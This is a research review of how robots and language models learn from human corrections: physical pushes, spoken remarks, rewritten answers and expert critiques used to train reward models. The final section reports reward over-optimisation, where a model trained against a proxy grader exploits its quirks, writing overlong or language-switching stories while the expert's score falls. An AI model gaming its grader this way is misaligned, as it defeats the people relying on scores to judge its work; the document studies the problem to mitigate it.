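A program wrote the reasons in these cube tests and named the right feature every time, so they were more dependable than a person's would be. Still, this approach avoids two problems with learning from remarks alone. The system doesn't have to imagine an improved motion, because both motions in each pair are real, and the length of the reason's vector doesn't affect the split. But the user has to watch two motions and type a reason, which takes longer than watching and commenting on just one.

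## Robot corrections with more than one reading

When a robot arm carries a cup of coffee too high above a table, the person beside it can push the arm down. The push lowers the cup, but it may also tilt it, slow it and pull it towards the person's body. The robot's designers have to decide which of these changes it should learn from. Remarks leave similar doubts:

| What is unclear | Example | Possible meanings |
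|---|---|---|
| Which feature | A downward push on the arm | Lower, slower or closer to the person |
| Which object | "Stay away" | From the laptop, the table or the person |
| How much | "Stay even further away from the laptop" | A few centimetres or half a metre |
| For how long | "Ignore the bowl now" | Until someone moves the bowl, or for good |

Image search requests can be ambiguous too, since one request can fit dozens of pictures. But people can also push a robot, guide its arm or move the things around it, which gives the system more evidence about what they mean.

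### One push, several features

Many robots treat a push as a disturbance and return to their planned path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) treats it as evidence about the person's reward function. The system bends the planned motion in the direction of the push, adds up each feature along both motions, and updates the weights it gives to the features:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

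Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, each $\Phi$ is a list of feature totals, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose a push increases closeness to the table by 0.4 and closeness to the person by 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 1, the two weights rise by 0.4 and 0.2. The robot will then bring the cup nearer to the person, who may not want that.

CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from a research centre at Berkeley, describes how Andrea Bajcsy and three colleagues approached this problem. They assumed that the person means to change one feature at a time, and updated only the feature that changed most. In the example, only the weight on closeness to the table rises. The person can still teach a second feature with another push.

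*Physical Interaction as Communication* tests both rules on a simulated person who tends to accidentally pull the cup towards themselves. This person had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature and 3.56 when it updated only one. The rules did equally well with a simulated person who pushed perfectly. The one-feature rule needs all features to be on a common scale, because otherwise the units affect which change is largest. It also picks the wrong feature whenever the accidental change is larger than the intended one.

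### When no known feature fits

Now suppose the person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright, but the robot has no feature for the cup's angle. The one-feature rule will still choose something, such as distance from the table. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add a check on whether any known feature explains the push. They compare the push with the weakest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

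$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

In this formula, $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the weakest equivalent push, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ reflects how much people avoid effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push almost straight down and waste little effort. Someone who pushes mostly sideways probably wants something else, even if the cup also drops a little. A push of strength 5 scores about 16 times higher if 4.9 would have been enough than if 3 would have.

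The system converts this score into a probability that a known feature explains the push, using recorded pushes from 12 people whom the researchers had told what to correct. It then scales the update by roughly that probability, so a push that no known feature seems to explain changes very little.

Another 12 people tested the check on a real arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The check brought the arm's motion significantly closer to the intended one when the robot lacked the feature they were correcting (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when the robot had it.

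The check can fail if a known feature happens to change along with the missing one. In a related test, people guided the arm through whole motions that kept the cup away from their bodies, and some of these paths also avoided a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the body, and it inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. Even when the check works, it only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing, and the person still can't teach it about the cup's angle.

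### A push and a remark together

A remark can clarify which feature a physical correction is about. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who steers a partly self-driving car away from some traffic cones. The car also leaves the centre of its lane, so the movement alone could mean that the driver wants to avoid the cones or to change the car's position in the lane. Saying "Stay away from the cones!" makes it clear that the correction is about the cones.

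QuickLAP gives the remark to a language model, GPT-4o, along with the amount by which the push or steering changed each feature. The model first marks the features that the remark is about. It then suggests a change $\mu_i$ to the weight of each feature $i$, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system combines this suggestion with the physical change, $\Delta\Phi_i$:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

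The term $\sigma_i^2$ is the uncertainty of the suggestion, which is close to zero when the model is confident and very large when it isn't. The term $\Lambda_i$ is the resistance to change, which is about 1 for marked features and very large for the others, so the others' weights hardly move.

With the simplest constants, the update adds 99% of the suggested change and 1% of the physical change when the confidence on a marked feature is 0.9. At a confidence of 0.5 it adds half of each, and at 0.2 it adds 6% of the suggested change and 94% of the physical change.

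Abi Nader and colleagues first tested this on a simulated arm that had to carry an object around a block. Pushing the arm away from the block also pushed it away from its goal. They measured the average squared difference between the learned and true weights, after scaling both sets to a standard length.

| What the update used | Error |
|---|---|
| Pushes alone | 0.102 |
| Pushes, but only on marked features | 0.100 |
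| Language alone | 0.043 |
| Language and pushes | 0.044 |

Adding the push to the language made no real difference, since the gap between the last two results is well within the margin of error. But the prompt for the "language alone" version already listed how much the push had changed each feature, so the language model had used that information before the formula added it again. Removing all physical information from the prompt raised the errors, because the model could not identify what remarks like "Be careful" referred to. The simulated person also had a clear aim that matched one of the robot's features, which made the remarks easier to interpret.

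The second row shows that marking the right feature by itself barely helped in this task. The improvement came from the model's suggestions about how far to change the weights. Marking helped more in a simulated road scene with a cone and a puddle, where it cut the error from 0.594 to 0.303, while the full method cut it to 0.076. Precise remarks worked better than vague ones. Across the driving scenes, the full method's error was 0.28 after "Be careful" and 0.17 after "Steer clear of the cone", compared with 0.51 for steering alone.

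The physical signal helped with less predictable users. Fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel while speaking to it. The combined method had a significantly lower error than either language alone (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040). Some participants gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the car's features. The model then assigns lower confidence to its suggestion, and the update relies more on the steering.

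One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it, and the combined update kept the system from learning the wrong preference. Another participant's "cone" came out as "coin", but the model inferred the right word because there was a cone in the scene. These are single cases, and Abi Nader and colleagues have not yet measured how well the method handles contradictions in general.

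### "Stay away" from what?

QuickLAP mostly uses words to interpret a movement. Masked IRL, a system by some of the same researchers, also uses a movement to interpret words. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, train a reward model on demonstrations that each come with a short instruction. The system describes each moment of the motion with 19 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. A language model marks the numbers that matter for the instruction, and training adds a penalty if the reward depends on the others:

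$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ matters and 0 otherwise, $s$ is one moment of the motion, and $s^{(j)}$ is that moment with number $j$ randomly changed. If the instruction is about the laptop, for example, changing the person's position should not affect the reward.

A simpler method, deleting the unmarked numbers, did poorly when the marks came from the language model, probably because a wrong mark removed information the reward model needed. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark. A reward model that received the instruction but no marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well.

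The quality of the marks depends on the instruction, so the system first rewrites vague instructions. It gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the shortest path passes over the laptop and the demonstration goes around it, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop". If several meanings fit, the model returns all of them.

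Hwang and colleagues tested the rewriting on six preferences, which were to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions lacked the object, as in "Stay close", and others lacked the relation, as in "Table". The model gave 1.12 answers on average, and the right meaning was among them 76.4% of the time. A random guess would be right one time in three when the object is missing and one time in two when the relation is missing.

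With the vague instructions, only 53% of the numbers the model marked were relevant. Rewriting raised this to 71%, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start. Rewriting also improved the reward models' predictions on new preferences, but the researchers trained those models on the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting, so a robot that rewrites each instruction once may do worse.

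### Adding a feature, widening it or dropping it

Both systems choose among features or measurements that their designers supplied. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which lets a user's remark change the list of features itself. Suppose a kitchen robot tracks its distance from its goal and from the fridge, and the user says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." A language model makes up to three edits. It adds distance from the stove as a feature and writes the code to measure it. It generalises this feature to distance from any heat source, which also covers the kettle. It masks distance from the fridge, which is irrelevant to the user's concern. Demonstrations then determine the weights of the remaining features.

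The researchers compared FLEX with a method that can only add features, a method that starts with a long list of features and can only mask them, and a single prompt that asks for a complete new list. The scores are averages over two simulated grid worlds and range from 0 for the worst possible motion to 1 for the best.

| Edits needed | FLEX | Only adds | Only masks | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
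| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

In separate trials of each edit, the language model made the wrong change 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking.

A longer test shows how a robot can behave well and still have misunderstood a correction. A robot carrying coffee learns to avoid a laptop after being told "Don't spill on my laptop." Someone then puts a phone beside the laptop. The robot has no feature for the phone, but it avoids the phone when it avoids the laptop, so the user sees nothing to correct. The mistake appears only when the laptop is gone and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. After the user says "Don't spill on my phone too", FLEX generalises the feature to all electronic devices.

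Twelve people typed corrections for sequences like this one. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding what they wanted than the other two methods they tried, adding only and masking only. But the researchers had given them ordinary preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense to guess the reason behind a remark, and the researchers acknowledge that this fails for unusual preferences. For example, a user who cares about the laptop only because it is borrowed would not want the robot to take long detours around an old calculator.

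### Moving the laptop instead

A person can also show which object matters without naming it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the system replays the same robot motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture and its distance from everything else on the table. If the person moves the laptop instead, the robot's motion stays the same, so only the laptop can explain why the motion became acceptable.

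Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. When the examples showed the arm moving away, all of their models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had stood, rather than the laptop itself. When the examples showed the laptop moving away, a model that used hand-built descriptions of each object's position relative to the gripper learned roughly the right area to avoid. Two models that had to learn these relations avoided too wide an area.

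The researchers made all the examples themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. They also have not compared it with verbal corrections such as "Don't spill on my laptop," which might have settled this case. Moving an object doesn't depend on a language model's guess, and it works for things that are hard to name. But it cannot express a preference about the robot's speed or posture, and moving one laptop doesn't show whether the person also worries about phones.

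### How much, and for how long

These systems are better at identifying which feature or object a person means than how much change they want. FLEX treats "Stay even further away from the laptop" as a remark about which feature matters and ignores "even further". QuickLAP can represent an amount because its language model outputs a number for each weight. To keep learning stable, Abi Nader and colleagues limit each number to five times the change that the physical correction made to that feature. A forceful remark therefore has a limited effect if the push is gentle. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could move an object just far enough to make the motion acceptable, which would show how much the distance matters to them, but have not tried this.

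Researchers have paid even less attention to how long a correction should last. In the coffee test, the user first says "Go near the bowl" and later "Wait, ignore the bowl now." FLEX removes the bowl from its list and starts the next correction from the shorter list. This was right in the test because the user had never really cared about the bowl, but another user might want the robot to ignore it only while the bowl is next to the laptop. The planner by Sharma and colleagues did distinguish temporary subgoals from lasting constraints. Developers who train language models on users' messages face a similar problem because they must decide how widely each remark applies.

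A robot can also misinterpret silence, because many methods treat a lack of correction as approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of its 64 trials. People more often withheld necessary corrections from the worse robot (p < 0.0001), although the researchers had expected them to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. People also gave unnecessary corrections more often to the better robot (p = 0.017). A method that treats silence as approval may therefore be wrong most often when the robot is performing badly.

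## Language models trained on answers revised after feedback

A language model can read a remark about its text and rewrite the text, whereas most robot systems need extra machinery to turn a remark into a new motion. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used this ability to produce training data. A person writes what is wrong with a model's answer, a model rewrites the answer to fix it, and the researchers train a model on the new version. They later named the method imitation learning from language feedback. The trained model needs no feedback in use because it has learned to write something closer to the improved answer on its first attempt.

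### One remark, five rewrites

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, applied the method to summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. The procedure for each post has five steps:

1. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions summarises the post.
2. A person describes the summary's most important fault, usually in a sentence or two.
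3. The same model reads the post, the summary and the remark, and writes five refinements.
4. The model answers a yes-or-no question about each refinement, such as whether it incorporates the feedback. The researchers keep the refinement with the highest probability of "yes", averaged over five wordings of the question.
5. They fine-tune GPT-3 to write the chosen refinement when it sees only the post.

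The final training example doesn't include the feedback. If someone wrote "mention that he has already apologised", the model is trained on a post and a summary that mentions the apology, with nothing to show that the feedback asked for it. The model has to infer from thousands of such pairs what people tend to find missing. The method can therefore teach a model what annotators generally want from a summary, but it can't record that one person wanted something unusual.

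### The method as Bayesian inference

Scheurer and colleagues justify the procedure as a form of Bayesian inference. It starts with the model's own probabilities over answers and updates them on the evidence that the answer is good:

$$P(y \mid x, \text{good}) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the post and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the current model writes summary $y$. Good summaries gain probability at the expense of mediocre ones. Sampling from this distribution directly is hard, because the model may almost never write a good summary unaided. Feedback provides a short cut, and the researchers sample instead from

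$$q(y_1 \mid x) \propto \sum_{y_0,\, f} \pi(y_0 \mid x)\, P(f \mid x, y_0)\, \pi(y_1 \mid x, y_0, f)\, e^{\beta R(x, y_0, f, y_1)}$$

The model writes a first summary $y_0$, a person comments on it ($f$), and the model writes a refinement $y_1$. Each refinement's score $R$ is the selector's probability of "yes", and $\beta$ sets how strongly that score affects the refinement's weight. If three refinements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and $\beta$ is 5, they get 69%, 25% and 6% of the weight. Scheurer and colleagues let $\beta$ grow without limit, so only the top refinement counts. Fine-tuning then makes that refinement more probable, and the cycle can repeat with the new model.

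Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model can also be interpreted as Bayesian inference, with the reward as the evidence. The argument for imitation learning has a weakness, because its formula depends on whether a refinement is good, while $R$ measures whether it follows the feedback. These agree only if the feedback covered everything that mattered and the refinement made nothing else worse.

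### Results on summaries

The experiments used GPT-3 models that are now long out of date, and only the largest could follow feedback. When asked to delete up to three named words from a sentence, models with 175 billion parameters got the result exactly right in 36% to 39% of cases, while smaller models did so in under 9%.

In the 2022 study, the researchers themselves wrote feedback on 100 summaries. They generated 20 refinements of each summary and chose the one closest in meaning to the feedback. Judges preferred summaries from the model trained on the chosen refinements to ones by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries.

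The 2023 study was much larger. For each of 5,000 posts, one hired annotator wrote a remark about one summary, chose between two others and wrote an ideal summary. The researchers could then compare three ways of using people's time. The table shows how often judges preferred each method's output to a human-written summary in two evaluations.

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
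| Instruction-trained GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% | Not included |
| GPT-3 trained on unrevised summaries | 27.3% | Not included |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, best of 64 | Over 31.3% | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements, best of 64 | Not included | 50.8% |

In the "best of 64" rows, the model wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the annotators' 5,000 choices picked one.

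Refinements beat human-written summaries as training data by 2.4 and 0.6 percentage points. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so a tie is just as plausible as the advantage Scheurer and colleagues emphasise. About half of the improvement over the untrained model also came from fine-tuning on unrevised summaries, which involves no feedback.

Pairwise comparisons did better than written feedback when each was used alone, although the reward model chose from 64 summaries each time, while the model trained on refinements wrote only one. Comparisons were also faster to collect, at 62 seconds each against 183 for a piece of written feedback. Writing a whole summary took 196 seconds, only slightly longer than writing feedback on one. Using both comparisons and feedback gave the best result, which suggests that they taught partly different things. To confirm this, the researchers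 would also have had to test the best of 64 summaries from a model trained on human-written or unrevised summaries.

The earlier result from 100 remarks did not recur when hired annotators wrote the remarks. The trained model won 19.6% of the time, no better than a model trained on unrevised summaries and worse than the model before this training. Scheurer and colleagues think the main reason is that their own earlier remarks often spelled out what the summary should contain, whereas the annotators' remarks were more varied. In the earlier experiment, the researchers had also judged the summaries themselves, comparing them with weaker human-written ones.

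Repeating the cycle for three rounds of 100 remarks each produced a model that did no better than one trained on 300 refinements from a single round. But a model retrained from scratch on the refinements from all three rounds had a win rate of 55.6% over the single-round model.

### Results on code

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, used the same method on short Python programs. One task was to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program failed to exclude zero and negative numbers, and the annotator explained that it needed to. A second model, trained on 44 human repairs, then rewrote the program. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, replaced the selector.

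The researchers collected feedback on 128 more tasks that the original model had failed in all 30 attempts. The second model repaired 78 of them at least once, and these 78 programs became the training data. On 100 test tasks, the share of programs that passed rose from 26% to 36%. Training on repairs written by people gave 33%, and training on the dataset's reference solutions gave 22%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions are harder to learn from because they look less like what the model would write.

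The researchers describe the method as needing only 122 pieces of feedback, 44 for the repair model and 78 for the final training set. But nobody could know in advance which 78 repairs would succeed, so the method actually needed 172. Annotators took 27 minutes on average to write one piece of feedback and the matching repair. Feedback from a language model was much cheaper but gave pass rates of only 19% and 25%, no better than the untrained model. Some of it was just "Great job!" in response to broken programs. The researchers didn't test training on comparisons.

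### Where the intent gets lost

Annotators said that 8% of their remarks on summaries left out another important fault, which is low given that the instructions asked for only one. When annotators wrote their own ideal summaries of the same posts, they addressed the main fault they had named in 74% of cases. The limit of 48 tokens, roughly 35 words, may have forced some of them to leave the correction out.

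The rewriting step lost far more. A randomly chosen refinement fixed the main fault 49.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the model rewrote the summary without seeing the remark. Selecting the refinement instead of choosing it at random raised the rate from 49.6% to 57.4%. If the training data were similar, more than four in ten of the revised summaries still had the main fault the annotator had pointed out.

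The selector was also weak, since judges preferred its choice to a random refinement only 56% of the time. Picking the longest refinement scored 65%, probably because 77% of the remarks were about missing information, which a longer summary has more room to include. A reward model trained on comparisons scored 63%.

Unit tests are a more reliable way to select repairs, but they check whether a program works, not whether it follows the feedback. To test whether the original model was using the feedback, Chen and colleagues gave it feedback about unrelated programs. The chance that at least one of ten repairs would pass fell from 13.8% to 4.0%, so it was. Even the trained repair model did worse when the feedback covered more bugs, much as some image search models do worse on requests with several parts.

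### Correct feedback that models don't follow

Later models are far better at rewriting, but they still fail to use much of the correct feedback they receive. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, was given the correct answer and explained what was wrong without revealing that answer. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the researchers' estimate of what a model would reach if it used all the valid feedback. On AIME, a mathematics contest, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that level.

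Jiang and colleagues sorted the remaining errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 made on four sets of questions. In 63% to 100% of them, the feedback was clear and correct but the model didn't use it successfully. Some of these failures may reflect a lack of ability, since a model can understand what is wrong with a proof and still be unable to repair it. But models also kept returning to the same one or two wrong options on multiple-choice questions, where ruling out each rejected option would eventually have led to the right one. The researchers found no link between these failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Discarding answers that had already failed helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

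In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly examined whether revisions followed the feedback. They had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions of code and written answers, using a prompt they had developed from 14 failures they found by hand.

| How much of the feedback the revision addressed | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Some | 34% |
| All | 44% |

In one case, an assistant that was meant to discuss only side jobs answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that it should have declined. GPT-5.2 made the same argument in all five attempts and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. With the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added a refusal on its third attempt. On coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet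 4.6 never did. A revision could also follow all of the feedback and still fail by breaking something that had been right.

Models may repeat their earlier answers partly because those answers are still in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message entered the conversation, the models wrote exactly the same call 19% of the time, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the increase came from the presence of the failed call, and the error message had little effect. This is a problem for corrections in general, because the model needs the item being corrected to interpret the correction, but may then copy it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) also found that failed revision runs often repeat whole outputs, and that runs with more repetition are less likely to recover later.

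The usefulness of feedback also depends on what the person giving it knows. On a benchmark of specialist knowledge, Yen and colleagues took the requirements that a model's first answer failed and measured the share that its best later answer met. That share was 36.5% for new attempts without feedback, 36.8% after critiques from a model that didn't know the marking criteria, and 73.8% after critiques from one that did. Feedback therefore helped when it contained information the model could not work out for itself. Users can usually provide such information when they comment on what they want.

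### Training on the feedback itself

Imitation learning from language feedback uses remarks to produce better answers and then discards them. The 2026 survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* arranges training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep, from the full critique to a single number.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on the full text of the feedback instead of reducing it to a score. They object that a score hides differences, since "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become 0.8. In their method, the model answers a question and a reviewer comments on the answer. The researchers then put the comment in front of the question and train the model to reproduce that answer. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns which answers go with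 which comments. When the model is used, the prompt starts with a favourable comment such as "Correct and clear", and the model writes an answer that fits the comment.

With enough data, the trained policy approaches

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y)$$

where $c$ is the comment and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. This is the Bayesian formula used by Scheurer and colleagues, with a specific comment in place of "good". Suppose the starting model writes a correct and concise answer 20% of the time, a correct but wordy one 50% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. The reviewer would say "correct and concise" about 80% of the concise answers, 10% of the wordy ones and none of the wrong ones. The products are 0.16, 0.05 and 0, so a model prompted with that comment should give the concise answer 76% of the time.

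The formula can't raise the probability of an answer that the starting model would never write. Luo and colleagues hope that language feedback can help with this limit. A model trained on feedback such as "correct but wordy" and "concise but wrong" may be able to write an answer that is both correct and concise, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing even if its training images didn't include one.

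In a second stage, the researchers prompt the model with a favourable comment to generate new answers, ask the reviewer to comment on them, and train the model on those new comments. If the model was prompted with "correct and clear" but wrote a muddled answer, it learns to associate that answer with "muddled".

Luo and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters, using comments written by GPT-5-nano. They mainly compared their method with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question and favours those above the group's average. GPT-5-nano also provided the scores for GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

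| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Comments therefore did about as well as scores. The lead of 0.3 points over the best rival in each column is too small to mean much, since changing the batch size alone moved the mathematics average by 3.4 points. But the model had clearly learned what the comments meant. After the first stage, it solved 68.5% of one set of problems with a favourable comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a damning one.

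Despite the paper's title, the researchers still used scores. They checked which answers were correct so that they could collect comments on one right and one wrong answer per question, and they used numerical scores to decide which comments counted as favourable. No people gave feedback, and the tests had right answers, so the results are weak evidence about learning a user's tastes. GPT-5-nano also wrote comments in the style of an ordinary user, which lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

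Comments about length caused the most trouble. When the favourable comments praised conciseness, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suspect a loop in which short answers earned praise for being short, which made later answers even shorter. Leaving out comments about length solved the problem, but it also excluded a common correction, asking for a shorter answer.

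Other recent methods keep a numerical reward and use feedback to find better answers for it to act on. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a 2026 paper on self-distillation, treats the model that has seen a critique as a teacher for the same model without one. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(x, z)\,\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, h)}\right]$$

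where $x$ is the original question, $h$ is the first answer together with its critique, $z$ is the revised answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference version of the model. The fraction compares the chance of writing the revised answer without the critique to the chance of writing it with one. $A$ weights each revision by how well it answers the original question, whereas Scheurer and colleagues copied one chosen refinement per post, however good or bad it was.

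*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines outside critiques with comparisons of several of the model's own attempts. It reports about 2.2 times the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning on scores alone. Critiques can also train the grader that gives the scores, as in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*.

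## Expert critiques used to train a reward model

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Christine Ye and Joe Benton train an inexpensive reward model on an expert's critiques of a sample of a language model's work. The reward model then scores everything the language model writes during reinforcement learning. One critique can therefore influence the scores of thousands of later answers, whereas imitation learning from language feedback uses each critique once, to improve the answer it is about. Their method is for tasks that have no checkable answer, where experts can judge the work well but not fast enough to grade all of it.

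### Over-optimisation and the training loop

Training against a proxy grader eventually leads to over-optimisation, where the grader's score keeps rising but the expert's score falls. Lambert's textbook attributes this to how strongly reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever satisfies the scoring function. In one run by Ye and Benton, a model's short stories suddenly became extremely long and switched languages.

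They therefore train in rounds:

1. The expert critiques and scores some of the model's outputs, and the grader learns from the critiques.
2. The model trains against the grader.
3. Training pauses when the expert's scores begin to fall. To find that point, the expert grades about 100 outputs after every 50 training steps.
4. The expert critiques outputs from the current model, the researchers update the grader, and training continues.

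Graders that learn by fine-tuning resist over-optimisation for longer, so the researchers skip the checks for these graders and update them every 250 to 800 steps.

The later rounds matter because the model's writing changes as it trains. Ye and Benton tested this by training the original story-writing model separately against the grader from each round. The second- and third-round graders brought the model to the level it reaches when it trains directly on the expert's scores, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not.

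In both settings, a stronger language model serves as the expert, and the grader starts as a copy of the model in training. In the first, Qwen3-8B writes 1,000-word stories on topics of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1 writes a detailed critique of each story, thinks about the score, and then gives one from 0 to 100. Its repeated scores for the same story typically vary by four or five points. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for AI alignment research and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which Claude Opus 4.5 critiques and scores.

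### How much of the gap each method recovered

Ye and Benton compare each method with the expensive alternative of letting the expert grade everything:

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{expert}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

$S_{\text{start}}$ is the expert's average score for the untrained model, $S_{\text{method}}$ is the average for the model after training with the method, and $S_{\text{expert}}$ is the average for a model trained directly on the expert's scores. Direct training raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but the expert had to grade on the order of 100,000 outputs. Recovering 35% of the gap therefore means a gain of about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

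The table shows the share of the gap each kind of grader recovered. The figures in brackets compare the number of outputs the expert graded with the number for direct training.

| How the grader learned | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's grading instructions, no critiques | 8% | 39% |
| From rubrics in its prompt, based on critiques | 35% (50 times fewer) | 35% (30 times fewer) |
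| By fine-tuning on critiques, smallest amount of data | About 80% (20 times fewer) | 100% (10 times fewer) |
| By fine-tuning on critiques, largest amount of data | 100% (3 times fewer) | 100% |

On plans, rubrics did no better than the expert's instructions alone, perhaps because Haiku 4.5 was already a reasonable judge. Fine-tuning on critiques worked well in both settings. The researchers also used the expert's feedback to improve the instructions for the writing task, without training the model. This recovered none of the gap on stories and 25% of it on plans.

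"20 times fewer" is still a lot of critiques. The smallest fine-tuning run on stories started with 3,000 and added 1,500 each round. If a human expert took 20 minutes to read a story and write a detailed critique, the first 3,000 alone would take 1,000 hours.

A human expert would also provide a more independent test. Here Opus 4.1 both trains the grader and scores the final work, so a story that exploits one of its quirks counts as a success. Direct training on the expert's scores has the same weakness. This training also eventually made the outputs repetitive, and the researchers chose by hand when to stop it, so what counts as 100% depends partly on that choice.

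### Why new rubrics stopped helping

To write a rubric, or marking guide, the expert model reads ten outputs, each with a critique and the cheap grader's assessment, and looks for what the grader tends to miss. It then writes instructions that a weaker model can follow. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics per round and kept the three that best matched the expert's judgments. Most of the expert's work went into choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, not writing rubrics.

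The measure of agreement comes from an approximation of what a training step does. Training makes a story more likely in proportion to its advantage, $A$, which is how far the grader scores it above the average for the same topic. The expert's average score then changes by roughly

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}\,[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{grader}}]$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose the grader gives three stories on one topic 80, 70 and 60, so that their advantages are 10, 0 and −10. If the expert gives them 55, 60 and 50, the products add up to 50 and training helps. If the expert gives the first story 45 instead, they add up to −50 and the same training does harm. The researchers therefore preferred rubrics that made the grader's advantages correlate with the expert's.

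Almost all of the improvement from rubrics came in the first round. After 350 training steps, new rubrics based on fresh critiques generally couldn't restore the agreement that rubrics had achieved at the start. The grader also began to give nearly every story close to full marks. Training depends on differences between scores for the same topic, so these scores provided little training signal. Ye and Benton conclude that once a model has optimised against a grader, it becomes harder to change the grader's judgement through its prompt. This is probably because the trained model has by then learned to write the kinds of story that the grader's underlying model overrates, and a new rubric doesn't change that underlying model.

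Their measure of agreement also nearly always predicted an improvement, even when the expert's score was falling. The approximation assumes small, smooth changes, but the stories sometimes suddenly became incoherent or far too long.

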